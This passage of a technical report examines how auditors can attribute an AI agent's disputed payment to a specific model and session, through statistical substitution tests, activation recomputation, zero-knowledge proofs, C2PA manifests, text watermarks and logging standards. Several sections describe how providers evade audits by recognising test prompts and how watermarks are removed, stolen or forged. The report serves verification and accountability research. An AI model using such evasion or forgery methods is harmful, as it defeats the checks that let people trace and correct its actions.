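MMD² = (average similarity within *P*) + (average similarity within *Q*) − 2 × (average similarity between *P* and *Q*).

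The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To judge whether a result is suspiciously large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

Cai and colleagues tried this test on quantised models, with 25 prompts and replies of up to 50 tokens. For smaller models, its power (its chance of detecting a real substitution) stayed below 20%. Its power was higher for 70-billion-parameter models when every reply came from the quantised copy, but fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, when only a fifth did. The researchers also trained text classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of a model. The classifiers told quantised copies from originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although earlier work had reached about 98% for entirely different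 models.

Honest providers cause a further difficulty, because they serve the same model with different settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allow for this by scoring how surprising each reply is to the advertised model. For a reply of *L* tokens, the score is

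*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where the sums run over the tokens from *t* = 1 to *L*. Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token that appeared (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the surprisal the model would expect at that position, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. The auditor finds the one temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero across all the replies, which absorbs most of the effect of an honest provider's settings. Replies from a different model tend to remain surprising at any temperature. The auditor counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the provider if the count exceeds a threshold, which was between five and eight out of 200 in the main tests.

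Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 honest services offering one of two open-weight models, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. When they replaced 10% of the replies with replies from a cheaper model, an audit of 200 requests detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost under $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of GPU time. Under the same calibration, model equality testing and another established test never detected the main substitutes.

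The method failed almost completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. The audit caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the replies. This matters for attribution because a provider that is slow to update, or that quietly reverts an update, would be serving such a substitute.

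These tests need the advertised model's weights, so they can't be used on closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. Bruckner (2026) avoids this requirement in *One Token Is Enough* by comparing the provider with a service that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own API. The auditor asks everyday questions with very short answers and compares how often each answer appears, using a few hundred output tokens at most. This can expose a reseller, but it doesn't work when the auditor suspects the developer.

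Some tests also flag a change of settings as a change of model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) report that their audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when they switched its reasoning effort between minimum and high. A deployer might well change that setting between two kinds of purchasing task.

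A dishonest provider can also detect well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues describe. Fresh, ordinary-looking prompts are harder to detect.

For the £18,400 payment, timing is a bigger problem. An auditor who arrives in June can test what the API serves in June, which is weak evidence about 3 March. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes the usual position of an outside auditor, who works after the event and has no control over the prompts or the provider's internal logs. Even if a test run on 3 March had shown that 10% of a batch of replies came from another model, the auditor still wouldn't know whether that model produced the payment request.

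### Recomputing the output

An auditor can use recomputation to check a particular past session if the company kept the text. The auditor runs the recorded prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the weights and checks whether the model would have produced that reply. This takes less computing time than generating the reply did, because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once instead of one after another.

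Checking a model by recomputing its output is difficult because the same model doesn't always give the same output. Computers round decimal numbers, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of addition depends on the type of GPU and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and gave 80 different replies. A recomputation check has to allow for these differences and still detect when a different model was used.

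*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lets an auditor check which model ran by saving a small part of the model's internal state. Each token produces thousands of numbers, called activations, in the model's last layer. Rounding mostly affects the small ones, so TOPLOC records the 128 largest once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. A 2,000-token session would need about 16 kilobytes. The auditor later recomputes the activations and compares their exponents (rough sizes) and remaining digits with the record. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much on average.

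In tests with several GPU types and software variants, at most 28 exponents differed when the right model was used, compared with at least 125 for a wrong one. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt, such as to praise tacos, changed at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, which used models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. For a 13-billion-parameter model, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token to generation, and validation took 81 milliseconds. Ong and colleagues warn that small prompt edits or slight further training would be harder to detect, and that the margin for 8-bit copies is narrow.

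The sensitivity to hidden instructions would help in the payment dispute. If the company had deleted a substantial instruction from its log after the payment, the activations recomputed from the edited prompt would probably not match those saved in March, provided the company couldn't also replace the saved activations.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC while training a model on computers that its developers didn't control. Verification ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The verifiers could also check only a random selection of batches, because the computers' owners didn't know which batches would be checked and lost rewards for invalid work.

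Matching activations prove only that someone ran the text through the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, feed it to the genuine model and save valid activations. They argue that a provider has little reason to do so, because running the genuine model costs as much as serving it honestly. That argument holds for a provider trying to save money, but not for one that wants to replace an embarrassing session with an invented one, because the computation would cost only a few pence.

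Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also checks how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, to each score and picks the token with the highest ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ. The noise comes from a random-number generator whose starting value, the seed, determines all its output. An auditor with the seed can recreate the noise and see which token the software should have picked. If the recorded token differs, the gap between the two tokens' totals measures how far the record departs from the expected result. Rounding causes small, rare gaps, and over 98% of tokens match exactly.

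Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured how well the average gap separated honest from altered configurations when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest batches. It separated 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit form, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model and a mixture of GPU types, the basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. A companion method that saves compressed activations detected 4-bit copies from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check how the model chose the tokens.

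The number of tokens limits what an auditor can conclude about one action. The message that requested the payment might be only 60 tokens long, too short for Token-DiFR to rule out a quantised copy. The whole session might be long enough, provided the company kept the full text and the seed. The seed must also be recorded before the session starts. Otherwise the company could rerun the session with many seeds and keep the version that suited it best.

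Both approaches require the model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or an auditor given access by the developer can use either approach. Token-DiFR also requires a provider that lets the customer set the seed. Customers can avoid this requirement by requesting replies at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for those requests.

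A provider could also give users the output of a cheaper model and run the genuine one only when an auditor asks for evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features, as a single hash, before seeing the auditor's query. In the paper's tests, every dishonest strategy either failed the check or forced the provider to run the genuine model at close to its normal speed.

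### Zero-knowledge proofs

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that binds the provider to them without disclosing them. For each reply, it then proves that the committed weights produce that output from that prompt. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights or trust any hardware, so the method would suit closed models.

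The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to make. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They also cite zkLLM, which took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check the proof, but the figure fits the proving time of under 15 minutes claimed in zkLLM's own summary.) At 803 seconds per pass, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would take more than 18 days.

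A provider can save compute by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider divides the model into layers, commits to the values passing between them, and then has to prove a randomly selected subset of the layers. If the provider had used a different model throughout, checking almost any layer would reveal it. A change to one layer is easier to miss, since an audit that samples 8 of 32 layers has a 25% chance of including it. The selection must come after the commitment and from a source the provider can't control. Otherwise, the provider could prepare only the layers it knew the auditor would check.

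For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, a proof took 94.8 seconds with a context of 8 tokens and 99.0 seconds with 16. The increase was small because most of the proving time comes from the weights, not the text. However, a purchasing session that includes an invoice would run to thousands of tokens, and these timings were measured in a configuration without the outside source of randomness that an adversarial audit needs. The paper also includes one run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

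Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, whereas models run on rounded decimals, so the computation in the proof may differ slightly from the one that produced the reply. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove what a commercial service runs, including its hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, in a form that anyone can check on an ordinary processor. It would allow small departures from the committed computation and sampling rule, up to public limits. That would give the auditor much of the missing information about a closed model, if the proofs were practical to produce.

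A valid proof would not show that the payment was right. Basu (2026) notes in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that a model can correctly compute a false answer. If the purchasing model misread the supplier's name, the proof would still be valid, because the committed weights did produce that misreading.

### What each method can establish

None of these methods can distinguish two sessions of the same model. All 64 purchasing sessions use the same weights and runtime, so checking either gives the same result for every session. A separate seed for each session would let the auditor match a transcript to a seed, but only the company's records would connect the seed to a session. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) comes closer with a billing scheme that ties the model deployment, the computation and the charge to one request. The auditor would still need the runtime's records, or a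 key for each session, to learn which session sent that request.

| Method | What it can establish | What the auditor still has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | The files match those a named signer approved | The signer, and whoever loaded the model | Hashing all the files |
| Remote attestation | Software with a known measurement requested a quote for this key | The chip maker, and everyone with physical access to the machine | 3% to 15% of throughput on one GPU (Cai and colleagues) |
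| Statistical tests | A batch of replies probably didn't all come from the advertised model | The reference copy, and that the provider didn't recognise the test | 200 requests, under $0.16 and 2–8 GPU-minutes (Mei and colleagues) |
| Saved activations | Someone ran this text through these weights | The copy of the weights, and the stored activations | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus recomputation (Ong and colleagues) |
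| Recomputation with a seed | These weights, with this prompt and seed, would produce this text | The copy of the weights, and the records of prompts and seeds | No extra computation for the provider; about 300 to 5,000 tokens to detect quantisation (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The committed weights turn this input into this output | The proof system, and the link between the commitment and the named model | 803 seconds per pass for 13 billion parameters; 95–99 seconds for 1.1 billion with sampled layers |

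## How can text, images and other outputs carry evidence of their origin?

Session keys help an auditor who has the deployer's or the bank's records. But people copy AI outputs into emails, documents and websites that don't include those records. A deployer can keep an output linked to its origin by attaching a signed description to the file or by hiding a signal in the content.

Suppose the purchasing agent also writes to suppliers, and the supplier that wrongly received the £18,400 refuses to return it. The supplier presents a PDF payment notice and a paragraph of text, pasted into an email, in which the agent seems to agree that the money settles an old debt. The auditor has to find out whether the agent produced either of them, and in which session.

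### Inside a C2PA manifest

C2PA, the standard for tying signed claims to content, stores these claims in a package called a manifest, usually inside the content file. The manifest starts with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which software created it and what edits someone made. One assertion can record that an AI model generated the content. Another, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the file. The hash excludes the manifest's bytes, because a manifest can't contain its own hash.

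The software that builds the manifest, called the claim generator, hashes the assertions and lists the hashes in a claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how the claim generator then signs the claim on a signer's behalf, using the signer's credential. A certificate in the manifest gives the signer's name and public key.

To check the PDF, the auditor verifies the signature on the claim, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, and compares the file with the hard binding. If the supplier changed the payment reference in the PDF, the file no longer matches the hard binding. If the supplier also replaced the hard binding, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the claim would invalidate the signature.

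The supplier could still discard the manifest and sign a new one with its own key. The auditor therefore needs a trust list, which names the certificate authorities whose certificates a checker should accept. A certificate the supplier made for itself would fail this check. A trusted certificate doesn't guarantee that the assertions are true, and someone who misuses a trusted signer's credential can produce a manifest that passes every check.

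### Whose key signs, and whether it can name a session

The company that runs an AI generator usually signs the files it produces, and one certificate can cover all of its output. The signature then identifies the company but not the session. Chan and colleagues note that C2PA claims can point to an instance's ID, although they are not IDs themselves. The purchasing company could put a session reference in an assertion. Because the signed claim covers both this assertion and the hard binding, moving the reference to another file would break the signature.

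The reference doesn't have to expose the employee. A random session ID contains no name, but if it appears in every file from a session, anyone who collects those files can link them. If one file reveals the user, they then know who requested the rest. The company can prevent this by giving each file its own random reference and keeping a private table that matches references to sessions. An auditor then has to rely on the company to look up the reference and answer honestly.

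Even a random reference may count as personal data if the company holding it can connect it to an employee. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, proposed limiting personal data in provenance records to what is strictly necessary or what the user has chosen to include, and enabling companies to remove such data on request. If the company removed the session reference in response to such a request, the file would still show its AI origin, but an auditor could no longer trace it to a session.

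CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an extension to C2PA, allows someone other than the claim generator's signer to add a signature. A named person or organisation signs a list of references to other assertions, which binds that party to the file independently of the main signature. A deployer could adapt this to AI instances by having the runtime sign the hard binding with the session's own key, *sk*₁. How reliably this identified the session would depend on how well the runtime kept session keys separate.

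### Recovering a manifest after someone strips it

Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest, and many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when they compress an image. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence of who made the file.

C2PA supports soft bindings, which identify content even after its bytes have changed. With a watermark, the generator hides a short identifier in the pixels and stores the manifest in an online database under that identifier. A checker extracts the identifier from a copy and looks up the manifest. Fingerprinting does not change the image. Software computes a compact description of how the image looks and stores it with the manifest, and a checker later searches for the closest match.

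The recovered manifest has a valid signature, but the screenshot won't match the hard binding, so only similarity links the screenshot to the manifest. A forger could copy the watermark from a genuine image into a different one, and the database would then return a genuine manifest for a picture the signer never saw. Fingerprints can miss small but important changes, since two payment notices that differ in one digit look almost identical. An auditor can use a soft binding to find the company's original, and should then compare the two documents in full.

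### A keyed watermark in text

Plain text has no file to hold a manifest. Software can hide data in invisible characters that are copied along with the text, but retyping the text or cleaning up its formatting removes them. A more durable watermark must be in the choice of words.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. The division changes with each preceding token, so the bonus doesn't favour the same words throughout the text, and a reader sees nothing unusual.

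Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the green tokens. If a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of *T* tokens written without the key should contain about *γT* green tokens. The detector measures how far the actual count, *g*, exceeds this:

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*).

With *T* = 200 and *γ* = 0.5, about 100 green tokens would appear by chance. If the text contains 140, *z* is about 5.7, and the probability of a score at least that high without the watermark is below one in 100 million. A detector that flags every text with *z* above 4 would wrongly flag about 32 of every million human-written texts. This calculation treats every token as independent evidence. A text that repeats one phrase 20 times breaks that assumption, so the detector should count each repeated combination of tokens only once.

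Text watermarks also work in a live service. In 2024, Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SynthID-Text, a different keyed method, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses without finding a loss of quality in users' ratings.

A watermark can only affect choices that the model is free to make. A model can phrase an apology for a late payment in many ways, but each digit of an account number has only one correct value. The watermark is therefore weakest in the amounts, dates and account details that a payment dispute is likely to be about.

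### From "AI-made" to a particular session

A watermark with a single key shows only that a text came from a system using that key. To identify a session, the watermark must also carry a number, called a payload. A payload of *b* bits can distinguish 2ᵇ sessions, so the purchasing company needs 6 bits for its 64 sessions. A provider that opened 10 million sessions a day would use up all 1,048,576 values of a 20-bit payload in about two and a half hours. It would then have to reuse them, so an auditor would also need to know roughly when the model wrote the text to identify the session.

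The simplest approach gives every session its own watermark key. The detector tries all the keys and reports the one that matches, but each extra key adds another chance of a false match. With 1,048,576 keys and a threshold of *z* = 4, about 33 keys would match any human-written text by chance. Raising the threshold to *z* = 6 reduces the risk to about one false match per thousand texts but requires more text. If 65% of a session's tokens are green, its messages reach *z* = 4 at about 178 tokens and *z* = 6 at 400.

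Another approach uses one key and writes the session number into the text bit by bit. The key assigns each token position to one of the 20 bits, and that bit's value decides which half of the vocabulary gets the bonus. In a 200-token message, each bit has about ten tokens. If 65% of them fall in the favoured half, a majority vote gets each bit wrong about 17% of the time, and the chance of reading all 20 correctly is about 2%.

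Stronger watermarks and error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a decoder can repair mistakes, make recovering the payload much more reliable. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recovered a 20-bit payload from 200-token texts 97.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) presents a scheme for tracing text to users. It can detect AI origin in a short excerpt and identify the user from a longer one, even if several users combine their outputs to hide the source. A deployer could use the scheme to identify sessions instead of users. A paragraph might then be long enough to show that the model wrote it but too short to show which session produced it.

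### Removing and forging a watermark

Rewording replaces the tokens that carry the watermark. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports that the pattern practically disappears after someone edits a text, translates it into another language and back, or runs it through an open model. However, in a 2023 follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect their watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, they needed about 800 tokens on average, which is much longer than most business emails.

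*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that makes many small random changes to watermarked text and keeps only those that don't reduce its quality. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a watermark can survive this attack only if adding the watermark noticeably lowers the text's quality.

Removing a watermark leaves the auditor without evidence, but forging one can make an innocent company or employee look responsible. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev sent ordinary requests to a watermarked model and recorded which tokens it used unusually often after particular words. From this they built an approximate copy of the watermark's hidden rules, which let another model write new text that passed the detector. The attack cost under $50 and could forge or remove the watermarks they tested with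 an average success rate above 80%. Those watermarks had no payload, so the result doesn't show how easily a forger could frame a chosen session.

The supplier might not need to learn the rules. Suppose the agent wrote a 200-token message, 140 of them green, saying that the payment "does not" settle the old debt, and the supplier deleted only the word "not". In the method above, this removes one token and changes the sorting for the next, so the green count falls by at most two. The value of *z* stays at about 5.5, and the watermark is still detectable in a message that now has the opposite meaning. Resistance to editing makes this problem worse. Qu and colleagues prove that their 200-token watermark tolerates about 17 edits on average, enough to change an amount or a promise while keeping the original session number.

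The supplier could also ask the agent to repeat a sentence and then present the answer as the agent's own statement. The watermark would be genuine, and only the surrounding conversation would show what had happened.

The company could forge a watermark too, because the key that detects these marks also creates them. As with a MAC, a judge who sees a match knows only that someone with the key could have made it. Some researchers have proposed embedding a digital signature in the text instead, so that people can check the mark without being able to create it. A signature takes several hundred bits, so embedding one requires much longer text than embedding a 20-bit session number.

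### Matching a text against the deployer's records

Text copied from a chat is the hardest output to trace, because copying removes the metadata and the text is often too short for a reliable watermark. The deployer can instead search its own records for the disputed text. A match can identify the session, user and time without that information having to be embedded in the text.

If the company doesn't want to keep readable copies, it can store a hash of every message. It should use a keyed hash, so that an outsider can't test guesses such as "We have paid your invoice" against the stored hashes. But a hash of the whole message won't match if the supplier quotes only half of it or changes one comma.

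Hashing short overlapping passages makes the search more tolerant of small edits. A 60-word paragraph contains 53 runs of eight consecutive words. Changing one word near the middle alters eight of those runs and leaves 45 intact, which is enough to find the original. But changing every eighth word, seven words in all, alters all 53.

A deployer that keeps the full text of outputs can search it by meaning. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They searched a database of 15 million AI-generated texts and recognised 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. That false-positive rate is too high for a match to be the only evidence against an employee, though it may be acceptable for detecting AI writing in general.

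Sessions that do the same work are also hard to tell apart when searching by meaning. Many of the 64 purchasing sessions will have included a message telling a supplier that a payment is on its way, and a paraphrase of that message could match all of them. The auditor would need details that appear in only one session, such as an invoice number.

Finding the exact paragraph in the records would show that a session produced it, provided the records are genuine. It wouldn't show that the agent sent it to the supplier, since an employee could have copied it from the screen. If the search finds nothing, either the agent didn't write the paragraph or the records are incomplete. The company controls those records, so unless an outsider can confirm that nothing is missing, its failure to find an embarrassing message is weak evidence that the agent didn't write it.

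### What EU law requires as of December 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Infostart, the authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

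The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories generally have to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't specify a metadata format, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the requirements. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens must have a watermark, even though detection may be less reliable near that length than in very long text.

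By 18 November, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission has judged the code adequate, but wrote in its opinion, quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Neither Article 50 nor the European Commission's code requires a mark to identify an instance. The code requires metadata to record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It encourages providers to add the system's name, the company and the time, and lets them include the model's identifier and version. It neither requires nor recommends a session or user reference, and it encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the additional metadata. A provider could therefore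 use the same watermark key for every conversation and still meet the marking requirement.

Logging outputs is optional under the code and isn't sufficient on its own. Signatories that do log outputs must limit retention, delete the logs once they have served their purpose, and let deployers and other users control what is stored and for how long. The purchasing company could keep its logs long enough to cover likely disputes, but an employee might be able to have the relevant output deleted sooner.

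The rules on detection would be more useful to the auditor. Signatories must provide a detection service, normally for free. They may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, including regulators, police and independent researchers, because its results can mislead. They must also let users download a signed result containing a hash of the submitted content, the time and an identifier for the detection service. The auditor could later use this to prove what the detector reported about the supplier's paragraph.

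Signatories must test how well their marks survive paraphrasing, repeated translation, attempts to remove them and copying onto other content. The code sets no minimum score, and companies may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Anyone checking a text of unknown origin has to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories must start to address this problem with a shared or compatible system by 2 February 2027.

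## What must the log record, and which standards and laws require it?

Signatures, attestation and watermarks omit some details that only the company's own records can provide, such as which employee opened a session and what the session had read. The runtime has to record these details as they happen, because many of them disappear when the session ends.

### One record for the disputed payment

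The runtime is the best place to write the log, since it receives the model's request, holds the session's key and gets the bank's reply. It should make one entry before contacting the bank and another when the reply arrives. If it waited for the reply, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry at all. For the £18,400 payment, the two entries together would contain these fields:

| Field | Content in the purchasing case | Question the auditor can't answer without it |
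|---|---|---|
| Session ID | The random 128-bit number from the session's signed statement | Which of the 64 sessions acted? |
| Parent session ID | Empty, or the session that this one branched from or that started it | Did the error begin in another session? |
| Sequence number | 12 and 13, counting from the start of the session | What happened before the payment, and is an entry missing? |
| Time | 14:03:06.9 for the request and 14:03:07.4 for the reply, in UTC | Was this session active when the bank received the request? |
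| Model version | The hash of the signed manifest | Which weights did the company claim to be using? |
| Configuration hash | A hash of the system prompt, tool definitions and settings | What standing instructions and limits applied? |
| Tool name | The payment tool and its version | What kind of operation did the model request? |
| Hash of the model's arguments | Covers the payee and amount as the model wrote them | What did the model ask for? |
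| Hash of the request sent | Covers the message that the bank received | Did the runtime change the payee or the amount? |
| Result | Success code, the bank's payment reference and a hash of the full reply | Did the payment succeed, and which line in the bank's log is it? |
| Key ID | A label for *pk*₁ | Which public key checks the signature? |
| User reference | A random string that the company can match to an employee | For whom was the session working? |
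| Approval reference | Empty, or the number of a separate approval record | Did a person approve this payment, and what did they see? |

The system prompt is the set of instructions a deployer gives the model before a conversation starts. Suppose it told the agent to call the accounts department before paying into a new bank account, and an engineer deleted that line. The model version would stay the same, and only the configuration hash would reveal the change. The company must also keep a copy of every configuration it has used, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't recreate it.

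The two hashes of the payment details help an auditor tell a mistake by the model from a fault in the runtime. For example, the model might name the right supplier, but the runtime might then look up the wrong account number. The hashes will differ even if nothing went wrong, because the bank requires its own message format. The auditor therefore needs both texts to compare, and uses the hashes to check that nobody has altered them.

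The same structured data can produce different hashes depending on how a program writes it, such as whether a payment's amount comes before or after the payee. The runtime can either save the exact bytes it hashed or follow RFC 8785, which fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers so that the same data always produces the same bytes.

Clocks on two machines can differ by more than the time between two payments, so timestamps alone may not be enough to match the company's entry to the bank's. The bank's payment reference matches them exactly. Within the session, the sequence number orders entries even when two have the same timestamp, and a jump from 11 to 13 shows that an entry is missing.

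The invoice that the session read belongs in an earlier entry than the payment, since reading a document is also a tool action. If entry 9 records the invoice, and entry 4 records a stored note about the supplier's bank details and which session wrote it, the auditor can check whether the invoice or the note contained the wrong account number.

### What the technical standards define

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that programs report about their own operation, which companies mostly use to find faults and slow services. OpenTelemetry describes work as a trace, made up of timed operations called spans. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call in which a model generates a response or requests a tool call. Other spans cover an agent's run and a tool's execution.

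The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the messages through which an AI system finds and calls external tools. The US government's main catalogue of security safeguards, NIST SP 800-53, covers the contents of log entries in a control called AU-3. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard written specifically for AI system logs, and its draft text appears in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). These documents cover different parts of the payment record:

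| Part of the record | OpenTelemetry | MCP (November 2025 version) | NIST control AU-3 | ISO/IEC 24970 (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Conversation ID | Optional ID for a connection | Identity of a subject or entity | Source identifier |
| Parent session | Links between spans in a trace | Nothing | Nothing specific | Links between entries, where risk calls for them |
| Model version | Model name | Nothing | Nothing specific | Payload |
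| Tool, arguments and result | Tool name, with arguments and result optional | All three | Type and outcome of the event | Event code and payload |
| Time | Start and end of each span | Nothing | When the event occurred | Timestamp |
| User | General-purpose user ID | Access token, if the tool requires one | Identity of an individual | Source identifier |
| Key and approval | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific | Payload |

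OpenTelemetry's conversation ID is the closest match to an instance identifier. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from developers of the website-building system Drupal, quotes the ID's definition as "the unique identifier for a conversation (session, thread)". A regenerated reply normally stays in the same thread, so the original and regenerated branches could share an ID although they are separate instances. An agent and its sub-agents can also share an ID, because the proposal would map Drupal's existing labels to the conversation ID, and one of those labels is identical for an agent and its sub-agents. The runtime should therefore also record its own session ID and parent session ID.

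The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Release 1.39 added support for MCP. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release.

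Updating the software may not update the log format, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that programs using version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing that version by default until their operator opts in to a newer one. Two parts of the purchasing system could therefore use different names for the same field, so each entry should include the version it follows. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample of one trace in ten is fine for finding slow services, but it would probably omit the disputed payment.

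An MCP tool call contains the tool's name and arguments, so the runtime has an exact copy of what the model requested, and the reply contains the result. The published specification advises programs that call tools to log their use for auditing, but it doesn't define an audit record, and MCP messages have no built-in signature. In the November 2025 version, the session ID belongs to the connection between the runtime and a tool, so calls from all 64 sessions would share an ID if the runtime sent them over one connection.

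AU-3 and its companion control AU-10 apply to US federal systems, and other organisations can adopt them voluntarily. AU-3 requires log entries to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of anyone or anything associated with it. The bank's one-line record of the payment would arguably satisfy most of this, with the service account as the identity. An organisation has to decide for itself to treat a session as the associated "entity".

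AU-10, the control on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable" evidence that a person, or a process acting on a person's behalf, performed actions the organisation chooses to cover. An AI session paying an invoice for an employee is a good example of such a process. NIST suggests using digital signatures and message receipts to obtain this evidence. It includes AU-10 only in its baseline for high-impact systems.

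The ISO/IEC draft is broader. A log entry can contain a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, a severity level and a payload with the main data. The source identifier may refer to a component, a system, a user or an outside observer, so naming the purchasing service would be enough. The draft requires links between entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Some of its documentation rules are more demanding. For example, a company would have to justify the accuracy of its timestamps and explain what happens when the log runs out of memory. The auditor would want to know whether the agent then stops paying invoices or continues without a log.

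It is unclear whether the standard had been published by the end of 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had just reached the final-draft stage in June. In November, a European standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. However, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, calls it ISO/IEC 24970:2026, the form used for a published standard. The same entry lists the European version as a final draft.

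Engineers have also submitted proposals to the IETF for agent audit records. These are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. Companies can borrow fields from them but shouldn't treat a draft as an agreed standard in a contract or an audit.

### NIST's questions about auditing

In NIST's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to achieve non-repudiation for those actions and tie them back to human authorisation. The planned project would link each action to the agent's own identity and track where prompts and other inputs came from.

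Intent is harder to log than actions. The runtime can copy a payment request exactly, but the only evidence of intent it can readily save is the model's written explanation, which may not describe what led to the payment. The explanation is still worth keeping because an auditor can compare it with the action. If the explanation refers to one supplier and the payment request to another, the mismatch helps locate the error.

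The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference notice. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. In November 2026, the NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The ten design tenets NIST published in October call for a tamper-evident trail but don't specify a log format that the purchasing company could copy.

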